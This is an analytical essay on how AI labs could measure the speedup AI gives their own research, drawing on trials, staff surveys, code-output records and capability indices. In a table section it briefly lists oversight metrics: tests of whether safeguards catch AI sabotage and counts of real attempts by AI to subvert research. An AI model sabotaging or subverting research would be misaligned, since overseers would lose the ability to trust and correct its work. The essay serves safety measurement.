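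*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* also describes a 2026 trial in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers worked both with AI and without it. With AI, the median completeness of their work more than doubled, but their median score on technical questions about the code fell from 100% to 87.5%. That lost understanding will slow down a lab that has to debug or extend the code later, and timing the original task won't capture the delay.

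Trials on research itself are rare. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports one in which 288 researchers formed 103 teams to check whether published social science results could be reproduced. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams that let it lead, but no better than teams without it. This suggests that gains in coding may not carry over to research, although checking published statistics is very different from training new models.

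*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomized. The studies vary so much in setting, tools and outcome that a lab could learn little about its own speedup from their average.

### A trial on machine learning work

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026, is the closest thing to the trial a lab needs. Bravansky and Mahamud gave every participant the same task of making a fine-tuning script (one that further trains an existing model) run as fast as possible. They randomly assigned each person to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

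Nobody had to work without AI, so people had much less reason to refuse to take part. They also didn't choose their tasks, so they couldn't withhold any. However, the 1.8x figure is a comparison between two models, so it doesn't measure the total help from AI. A lab could repeat the comparison for each new model and multiply the results, but the errors would build up. If each of four comparisons could be off by a factor of 1.2, their product could be off by a factor of about 1.4, even if the errors were unrelated. The lab would also need to compare the first model with unaided work.

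The task probably suits AI because it has a clear score to improve. AI could produce a 1.8x gain on a fine-tuning script but a much smaller gain in choosing what to study.

### A trial a lab could run on itself

In July, METR (2026) still considered it very difficult to run an accurate experiment comparing researchers with and without AI. But a lab has some advantages over METR. It employs the participants, so it can assign them tasks, and it keeps its old models.

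One option is a task-level holdout. Managers choose tasks from the team's existing work list, so that researchers can't leave out the ones they dread. The researcher forecasts how long each task would take without AI, and then a random draw marks some of the tasks as AI-forbidden. If someone drops a task after the draw, the lab keeps it in the records with its forecast, so it can at least see how much work is missing from the results.

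Working without AI is harder to define than it used to be, because a researcher who writes every line by hand still depends on code, tools and reviews that agents produced. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials, and one recurring complaint was that control groups had easy access to AI. People may also get worse at working without AI as they fall out of practice, which would make AI look more helpful. A holdout therefore measures how much a lab would lose if it switched AI off tomorrow, which may be more than it has gained from AI since 2022.

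Staggering access to a new model avoids making anyone work without AI. Before an internal release, the lab randomly assigns some teams to get the model immediately and others to get it three weeks later. The delay is a drawback, but most labs could fit it into an ordinary rollout. The random order is essential. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used differences in when 718 firms adopted AI coding tools, but those firms chose their own dates, so early and late adopters may have differed in other ways.

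The lab also has to choose which outcomes to compare. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) describes a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard on an accidental experiment. A US export-control order cut developers off from Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, and most went back to Opus 4.8. The rate at which their work was merged barely changed. That could mean that the newer model helped little, or that merging depends on reviewers, who worked at the same speed with either model. A lab could distinguish these explanations by recording time on tasks as well as merged work.

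Research teams also share code and ideas, so teams without the new model benefit from those with it. This shrinks the measured difference. It also means that the lab should count teams, not tasks, when it calculates the result's precision, and even a big lab may have only a few dozen teams.

The third option is a fixed task set, as in METR's pilot. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes experiments in which engineers regularly try newly collected tasks with different models, and notes that several experiments could share the same tasks. A lab could include an old model in every round as a common reference. It should freeze the version of each model for the length of the trial, a remedy that interviewees suggested to Paskov and colleagues. The tasks have to be new to the participants, because having solved a task before would affect how they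 perform on it.

The best core for a lab's trial seems to be a fixed set of tasks that covers experiment design and interpreting ambiguous results as well as coding. These tasks are artificial, but their bias doesn't automatically get worse as models improve. The lab could then use a small holdout on real work to check whether they give roughly the right answer.

### How many tasks it takes

Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving METR's interval would take four times as many tasks, or 984. With the same 19% slowdown, the interval would then run from about 10% to 29%. At two hours a task and METR's original pay rate, the work would take about 2,000 hours and cost about $300,000. METR's follow-up suggests that this estimate is optimistic. It had over 800 tasks in all, yet the interval for its 47 new developers was only about a fifth narrower than the 2025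 interval on the regression's logarithmic scale.

A lab can easily afford the trial, but time is more of a problem because the tasks that matter are now much longer. If a typical task takes a researcher 40 hours without AI, the 492 tasks in the AI-forbidden group would take almost 20,000 hours, or about ten years of work for one person. The lab can reduce this by forbidding AI on only a tenth of tasks. It would then have to record about 2,700 tasks for the same precision, but researchers would do only about 270 of them without AI, and they would have done the rest with AI anyway.

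A trigger probably doesn't need that much precision if it uses a single overall figure. METR's 2025 interval allows for an error of about 1.17x in either direction. If a trial with the same scatter measured a task speedup of 4x, the interval would run from about 3.4x to 4.7x, well above 2x. Withheld tasks could cause a much larger error. The reason to use 1,000 tasks is that a lab needs separate figures for different kinds of work to estimate labor uplift, and measuring four kinds at METR's precision would take 984 tasks.

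Trials are also slow. METR began its follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it six months later, by which time developers were using newer models. A lab that wants a monthly reading will need a quicker measure, such as a survey, and can use trials to correct it. To work out the correction, the lab can ask trial participants after each task how much time they think AI saved, then compare their answers with the measured times. METR's developers were off by a factor of 1.5 in early 2025, but nobody knows whether people who now supervise several agents at once make the same mistake.

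## Asking researchers how much faster they work

A survey is the easiest way for a lab to estimate its labor uplift. Staff can answer in a few minutes, even about a model the lab hasn't released, and nobody has to work without AI. Anthropic has asked its own staff at least five times since August 2025, and their answers have risen from 1.5x to about 12x. But respondents have to estimate how much they would have got done without AI, which they can't observe.

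### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 people who had founded or managed something. On average they had programmed for 12 years but had used AI agents for only seven months. One question was about speed, or how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three more were about value, meaning whatever the respondents, their teams or their bosses would find valuable:

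- How many months would it have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, would the team have to hire as a replacement?
- What fraction of the value would the respondent have produced without AI?

The median answers were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. AI can raise speed without raising value. Suppose an academic spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week as she did before and uses the other four to build a website with AI. The website would have taken 30 times as long by hand, or 120 hours, so her week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, a speed gain of 3.9x. But she would never have spent three weeks on that website. If it is worth no more than what she used to do in those four hours, she has gained no value. METR expected many cases like this and was surprised that the medians weren't further apart.

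The extra tasks aren't always trivial. One Anthropic researcher told METR that before AI, staff skipped some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Some of those experiments must have been worth running. Value is still the better quantity for a speedup trigger because it is closer to labor uplift.

METR also asked about value at three dates, using the same wording. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3x in March 2025, estimated 2x for March 2026 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The recalled figure is close to what the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed at the time, but those developers were in fact working more slowly with AI, so the match doesn't show that the recalled figure is accurate.

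METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group. They knew about the perception gap from the trial and may have corrected for it, or overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps less. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation. If that is right, a lab could get better answers by telling its staff about the gap, but it should tell them before the first survey. Otherwise the speedup will seem to fall when staff learn about the gap.

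METR found little support for very high answers. Seven people gave 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described results that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do, and two gave too little detail to judge. The last person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that this increased speed or quantity more than value.

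### Anthropic's polls of its own staff

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. Anthropic published later results mostly in system cards, the documents a lab releases with a new model.

| Date | Model | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude models of the time | 132 engineers and researchers | productivity boost | 1.5x |
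| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | fewer than 20 people, all heavy users | productivity uplift | median 2x, mean above 3x |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | productivity uplift | median 2x, mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 130 staff, in a Slack poll | productivity uplift | about 4x |
| October 2026 | best internal model | staff voting by emoji in Slack | how much faster they do their own work | about 12x on average |

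The steady rise across these surveys is less informative than it looks, because almost everything about them changed from one to the next. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the median stayed at 2x while the mean fell, so anyone following the mean would have concluded that the newer model helped less. In such small samples, one person can move the mean a lot. The Opus 4.6 respondents reported gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or 2.5x, and leaving out the highest answer lowers that mean to about 2.2x.

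Anthropic reported a geometric mean of 4x for Mythos Preview, a measure that gives less weight to very high answers. The Decoder reports that the median was the same. Staff productivity had doubled within about a month compared with the Opus 4.6 median, or risen by a factor of 1.6 compared with the Opus 4.6 mean. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat below 4x.

It was also unclear what the 4x figure measured. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic hadn't said publicly what it meant by productivity uplift or how much it believed the figure. The company later published more about the survey in the Opus 4.7 system card. Greenblatt thought employees who had considered the question carefully would put their labor uplift closer to 1.5x than 4x.

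The 12x figure is even weaker evidence. According to Brinsa, METR treated the emoji votes behind it as very loose evidence. The figure is close to the labor uplift of about 10x that Cotra infers, but the polls asked about speedup, which should be much larger than labor uplift, so the match gives little reassurance.

In a podcast released in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. That same month, the median respondent reported 2x from Opus 4.6. The figures are compatible if Amodei meant overall progress, since a 2x labor uplift speeds up overall progress by only about 1.2x. Or he may have thought that his staff were too optimistic.

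### Why people overestimate

Researchers who finish a task with AI know how long it took, but they have to guess how long it would have taken without AI. A new model can make that guess worse. People tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their week, which the model has just made quick, and haven't yet noticed the slower tasks that fill it now.

A researcher who counts only the time to a first draft also leaves out review. She may remember the ten minutes she spent instructing an agent but not the hours she later spent checking its work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools to keep track of what the agents are doing, which takes time that researchers may also leave out.

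Enthusiasts are also more likely to answer. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took its survey, although METR's own staff and their contacts responded much more often. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so a sample with too many heavy users will produce a median that is too high. Anthropic's staff have an additional reason for optimism, since they are estimating the usefulness of their own product. (In their defense, they have had more practice with agents than almost anyone, and that may have made them better judges.)

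Even if every answer were accurate, the average wouldn't be the lab's overall speedup. If AI makes every engineer four times as fast but one small team still approves training runs at its old pace, the lab speeds up only until that team is fully occupied. Managers can move people to the bottleneck, but probably not as fast as new models create other bottlenecks.

Labs have little evidence on how much to discount researchers' answers. Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments have, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better AI explains some of the difference. METR knows of only one study that measured both perceived and actual speedup in the same people, its own 2025 trial. That trial's estimate of the perception gap, 1.5x, comes from 16 developers using tools that are now long out of date.

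As a rough correction, dividing the 4x for Mythos Preview by 1.5 gives a speed gain of about 2.7x. In METR's survey, value gains were between about half and two-thirds of speed gains. If the same was true at Anthropic, the value gain was between 1.2x and 1.8x, a range that includes Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x. However, Kwa estimates from Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone gave researchers an uplift of more than 2x in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that the correction is too large. The same correction reduces October's 12x to between 3.7x and 5.3x, about half of what Cotra infers. A lab could therefore use the same poll to support almost any threshold between 4x and 12x, depending on how much of the correction it accepts.

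### What surveys can still do

A constant bias matters much less for measuring changes in speedup than for measuring its level. If people always report 1.5 times their true speedup, a rise in their answers from 2x to 6x still means that the true speedup has tripled. A lab could therefore watch for a sharp rise without knowing the true level. But the bias probably isn't constant. As agents make more tasks quick to do, people will do more work that they would never have done by hand, and the gap between how much faster they work and how much more value they produce will grow.

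This would at least make a survey-based trigger more likely to fire early. Trials tend to underestimate the speedup because some tasks are withheld from them. A lab that runs both can treat the trial result as a rough lower limit and the survey result as a rough upper limit. If both exceed the threshold for moving labor to safety, the lab has little reason to wait.

Respondents are also fairly consistent. METR removed only 10 of its 359 responses for poor quality, and answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated. However, a person who would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month, and METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate, since the developers in the 2025 trial were consistently wrong.

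### METR's review of the February risk report

Surveys can also understate what AI can do, especially when people know what depends on their answers. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for autonomy, so the company used its 16-person survey as the main evidence in its February 2026 risk report that the model could not automate AI research. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

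METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which appeared in May, objected most strongly to the answer options. The survey defined the lowest option, "unlikely", as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was one in a thousand and another who thought it was 40% would have ticked the same box, so sixteen people ticking it would not have shown that the risk was very low. METR also doubted that staff could judge the limits of a model they had used only briefly.

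Parts of the survey's design also encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed a stricter tier of safeguards, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people nevertheless gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR expected the company to correct this.

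METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. It added that even a reliable "no" to whether the model could replace a researcher would not have ruled out a large speedup. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only set the direction, progress could speed up enormously without the model replacing any researcher. Labs therefore have good reason to ask about speedup directly.

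### Running a better survey

A lab should first choose a wording and keep it the same in every round. METR's question about months is the best starting point because it nearly defines labor uplift. Someone who would have needed three months without AI to match last month's work has an uplift of 3x. The question about copies measures something else, since extra people are worth less than extra time. Many of METR's respondents complained of fatigue, so the lab should keep the survey to one or two questions. If it later changes the wording, it can ask both versions for one round to keep the old and new results comparable.

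Respondents should fill in the numbers themselves, and the survey shouldn't mention what the lab hopes or expects to find. The lab should also decide in advance which average to use. The geometric mean makes sense if people tend to be wrong by a certain factor, as METR thinks plausible. Ideally an outside group would ask the questions, as Redwood Research suggests, and would use the same ones at every AI company. Redwood would most like to hear from employees who understand exactly what the different kinds of uplift mean. A page of worked examples at the start of the survey, such as the one about the academic and her website, would give everyone some of that understanding.

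If a lab surveyed a fixed panel, drawn at random from its technical staff, it wouldn't mistake changes in who answers for changes in speedup. It could also compare each person's forecasts with what they later report, which METR hopes to do with its own respondents. If answers vary about as much as they did for Opus 4.6, chance could move the geometric mean by a factor of about 1.3 with 16 people, but only 1.1 with 130. Beyond that size, the lab would do better to work on reducing the biases than to add more people.

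METR recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity at the company, how much more value the staff are producing. Managers see what a team finishes, so their answers should reflect review delays that individuals forget. They also decide what to spend on AI tools, so they have reason to consider what the tools are worth. But they can't observe what the team would have produced without AI either, and a manager whose budget depends on AI looking useful has an incentive to overstate the gain. The lab should ask managers and the panel the same question, and investigate any team where their answers differ widely.

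Another way to test the answers is to ask what people would give up to keep AI tools. METR's median respondent would sacrifice 29% of a month's salary to keep them for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries and partly because most of the benefit of AI goes to the employer. It suggests asking what employers would accept in exchange for losing the tools, and taking the tools away from some respondents for a month so that people take the question seriously. A lab could ask each manager how many extra researchers would make up for a month without AI. A manager who reports a 10x uplift but would settle for two more people on a team of ten must be wrong about one of them.

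Transcripts of AI use offer an easy way to check reported time savings. METR (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for the tasks in 5,305 transcripts. The transcripts came from seven of METR's technical staff, who used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. These figures are at best a soft upper limit, because they include tasks that nobody would have done by hand. They are also still guesses, made by a model instead of a person. A lab could use them to spot survey answers that are far too high, but not to correct the rest.

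To correct the panel's estimates of their own speed, the lab needs timed tasks, which part of the panel could do every few months. If those people believe they were six times as fast with AI but the measured speedup is four, the lab would divide that round's survey answers about speed by 1.5. Timed tasks can't correct for work that people take on only because AI makes it quick, since the lab chooses the tasks. To estimate how much of that work there is, the lab could ask the panel to list what they did last week and mark what they would have done without AI.

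## Reading speedup from code, usage and output records

Unlike a survey, a lab's output records cover everyone, every day, without relying on memory. But they measure activity, and a lab can become much more active without doing research much faster.

### Agent hours and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI published a detailed set of such records in September 2026. Its best-known figure is 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. OpenAI calculates this by adding up the time its agents spend running and counting every eight hours as a workday, so the figure isn't the same as three extra days of research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours of running time, so the average researcher has the equivalent of one agent running around the clock.

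If a researcher sets five agents to work on the same bug and keeps the best fix, she uses five times the agent hours for one fix. A new model that does the same work in half the time would halve the agent-workdays while speeding up research. An average can also hide large differences between people. The median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, but a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. In separate usage data, OpenAI found that by June users at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day.

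The number of experiments per active experimenter is closer to research output. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over that period, and more chips allow more experiments even without agents. The count also gives a ten-minute test the same weight as a week-long run.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. That definition allows for interventions,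 but directing agents takes time that a count of agent hours leaves out.

The number of help requests in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels may be more trustworthy than more obvious records, because people have little reason to inflate or suppress it. Researchers now post fewer requests there, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the traffic. The drop probably means researchers spend less time waiting for answers.

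OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with any of these metrics, because human work and computing power may hold it back. The company believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research but doesn't estimate by how much. A lab with a speedup trigger would have to convert records like these into an estimate of the speedup.

### From eight times the code to labor uplift

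Anthropic's figure for code output is the best test of converting output records into a speedup estimate. The amount of code its engineers merged per person per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, though it adds that it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines.

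The share of code that AI writes is a worse measure. Redwood Research argued in October 2025 that engineers could have AI write 90% of their code and still be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Claude already writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, so this share can't rise much further even if research gets much faster.

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out labor uplift from the eightfold rise in code. He treats code and everything else a researcher does (thinking, writing, running experiments, talking to colleagues) as two inputs to research. In the Cobb-Douglas version, labor uplift is

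$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where *M* is the increase in code output and *β* is the fraction of time researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. This assumes that AI doesn't help with anything except code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.22x.

Kwa then uses a CES function, which allows code and other work to be complements or substitutes. If they are complements, researchers spend less time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made them extremely fast at it. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough.

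| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row, partly because code output happens to have risen by a factor close to 7.4, the point at which the elasticity matters least. Kwa also considers the first row implausible, because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding.

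AI probably speeds up work on a throwaway script more than work on the code for a major training run, but the model so far applies the same speedup to all code. Kwa therefore gives high-stakes code only a third of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, so a 22.6x speedup on low-stakes code corresponds to 2.8x on high-stakes code. The uplift is then 2.66x if low-stakes code used to take 30% of coding time, and 2.33x if it used to take 90%. His central estimate for the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5x.

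The result depends much more on *β*. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. In the Cobb-Douglas version, the uplift is 1.9x if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding and 4.3x if they spent 70%. The uplift is below 2x if *β* is less than a third. Anthropic could probably measure its own *β* from old calendars and code logs, which would improve the uplift estimate more than any refinement of the formula.

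### Verbose, trivial and unnecessary code

Even with the right *β*, the estimate could be too high, because AI often uses more lines to do the same job and a line of code may therefore accomplish less than it did in 2024. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks with and without AI, and their finished changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they used it. Using a middle value of 1.83, Kwa reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4x and the uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x. He doubts that verbosity explains much of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times its old level.

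A lab could measure verbosity directly by having an agent remove every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code, then comparing how much each sample shrinks.

Researchers also write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Customers may well have benefited, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to this for four years, and it may have done little for research. (Such stories are also a poor guide to the average, since, as METR warns, reports of what AI has contributed are biased toward successes.)

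Kwa's model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research. If they enjoy working with agents, they may write code for its own sake, and the extra code will lead the model to overestimate how valuable code is. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets more useful, whereas verbosity should stay closer to a constant factor.

Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2x. That seems too confident. If code is 1.83 times as long as it used to be, and half of what remains after adjusting for length is worthless, useful output has risen 2.2x and the uplift is about 1.5x. Neither assumption is extreme, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

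The rise over time is more convincing. Code per person more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If verbosity and the share of worthless code stayed about the same, labor uplift rose by a factor of about 1.8 in those two quarters, whatever its starting level.

### Where the extra output gets lost

Code has to pass through review and testing before anyone can use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

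He and colleagues estimated AI's part in this by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same month. Output rose by about 12% at adoption and kept growing with use, for a total gain of roughly 1.5x. Even this comparison doesn't isolate AI's effect, because developers chose when to adopt it. Two other methods gave much smaller effects.

A public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but they don't seem to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Neither check rules out verbose code, which would also make pull requests longer.

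The company kept merging code at this rate partly by relying on less human review. Total pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The company reversed changes at the same rate as before, so quality didn't collapse, but that rate misses many defects. In a research lab, an unnoticed bug could spoil an experiment and waste weeks of work, and a count of merged code would not include that loss.

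Usage records would have misled the company much more. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20x, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7x. A trigger based on spending would have fired long before one based on output.

Public AI projects have the same problem with review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, but less than 30% of changes from contributors who ran fleets of agents. A lab should therefore record how much of its merged code a person has reviewed. If output rises while review falls, some of the apparent speedup may only be postponed work.

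*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the losses at each stage of software production. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer a year earlier. The tools included autocomplete, interactive agents that a developer supervises, and autonomous agents.

| Stage | Interactive agents alone | All three kinds of tool |
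|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8.4x | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.2x | 1.3x |

Commits rose by 180% with all three kinds of tool, but releases rose by only 30%. The number of new apps in the major app stores also grew, but total use of new apps didn't.

Developers using interactive agents produced 8.4 times as many lines of code, slightly more than the rise at Anthropic, but released only 20% more software. Kwa's formula would give them an uplift of 2.9x.

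Demirer and colleagues attribute the losses to bottlenecks in human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. In their model, if a stage depends equally on both, an unlimited supply of code would raise its output by only 26% unless people put more effort into that stage. The calculation leaves out developers' ability to spend less time coding and more time reviewing, which Kwa's model includes.

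These results don't refute Kwa. Releases are a crude measure, since one release may contain far more improvements than another, and many public projects have no reason to release more often. A research lab also benefits from code that it never releases, such as a script that rules out a bad idea. Still, an eightfold rise in code is compatible with a small rise in finished work. A lab should look for records near the end of its process, such as how many tested improvements make it into the main training run. The monthly count will be small and therefore noisy, but verbose code can't inflate it.

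### Which records could feed a trigger

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for AI research automation in March 2026. Two, trials and staff surveys, measure speedup fairly directly. Another four concern how well people can oversee AI: tests of whether a lab's safeguards catch sabotage, tests for misaligned behavior, counts of defects in AI-produced work, and counts of real attempts by AI to subvert research. These four could help a lab decide where to send the labor that a trigger frees up, but they can't measure speedup. The other eight could contribute to a trigger.

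| Metric | Possible sign of speedup | How it misleads if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | more time directing and checking agents | hours can shift because priorities change |
| Use of computing power | larger share for agents inside the lab | cheaper models reduce the share |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | rising share | bigger training runs also raise it |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | fewer people, or a wider gap between them | AI can make researchers more valuable, so the lab hires more |
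| AI's part in major decisions | AI shapes more of them | staff may understate it, and the decisions may be worse |
| Actions AI may take without approval | longer list | practice may differ from policy |
| Scores on AI research tests | rising scores | tests leave out the messier parts of research |
| Computing power needed for a given capability | faster decline | the cause may be something other than AI |

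Records of researchers' time seem the most useful of these. Kwa notes that knowing how much time Anthropic's staff now spend coding would narrow down the elasticity in his model. Time records would also show how many hours go into checking agents' work. Software could collect these records by classifying what is on each researcher's screen, but it would miss thinking done away from a computer, and staff may reasonably object. Anonymous records from a random sample of staff might be an acceptable compromise.

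The lab's use of computing power is a good second choice because labs already track it closely. However, Chan and colleagues consider this data highly sensitive, since competitors could learn a lot from it about a lab's resources and productivity, and they suggest that governments collect it confidentially. The list of actions AI is permitted to take works better as a backup check. If AI may launch large training runs without anyone's approval, the lab should assume that research is already heavily automated and measure the speedup again immediately.

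Chan and colleagues' main concern about using these metrics to predict progress is that they could miss a sudden speedup, and no combination of the metrics fixes this. AI could do nearly all of the research while people still set its direction, and that one human task could hold back the whole lab. If AI then learned to set direction, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

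A lab should therefore use its records to decide when to measure again, rather than wait for them to reach a fixed multiple of their old level. If code per person has doubled since the last survey, or AI has started to do the task that takes up most of researchers' remaining time, the lab should repeat the survey and the timed tasks within weeks. A false alarm would take up only a few days of staff time, so the lab can set these thresholds low.

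## Measuring the pace of AI progress and AI's part in it

Besides studying its researchers, a lab can measure how quickly its models are improving. If they are improving faster than they used to, overall progress has sped up, whatever staff believe about their own productivity. Anthropic defines its doubling threshold in terms of this acceleration. To measure it, a lab has to put all its models on one scale, check whether the trend has become steeper, and work out how much of the change AI caused.

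### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark can show a trend over several years, because older models all score near zero on a hard test and newer ones soon score near 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, addresses this problem by combining more than three dozen benchmarks into one score, using at least four scores for each model. Epoch AI launched the index in October 2025 after working with researchers from Google DeepMind.

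The method comes from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and the model's expected score on that benchmark is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(C - D)}}$$

where *k* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *k* that together come closest to reproducing all the known scores. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a *k* of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50% on it, one at 160 scores 73%, and one at 170 scores 88%. A model at 200 scores 99.3% and one at 210 scores 99.8%, which is too small a difference to measure, so Epoch needs harder benchmarks to tell those two apart. Two models don't have to take the same tests, as long as other models have taken both sets.

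Epoch recently switched to a Bayesian calculation, which gives better-justified ranges for each score, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Close rankings are still uncertain. For example, Epoch now gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

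The index's units are a bigger problem for measuring acceleration, because ten points near the top may not be the same gain in capability as ten points near the bottom. Using the S-shaped formula means assuming that most tasks in a benchmark are of middling difficulty, with few very easy or very hard ones. If a benchmark has more very hard tasks than that, going from 90% to 95% takes a bigger gain in capability than the formula allows for, and recent progress has been faster than the index shows. If it has fewer, recent progress has been slower than the index shows.

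### Estimating a change of slope

The simplest test for acceleration is to fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date:

$$C(t) = a + bt + c\max(0,\ t - t_0)$$

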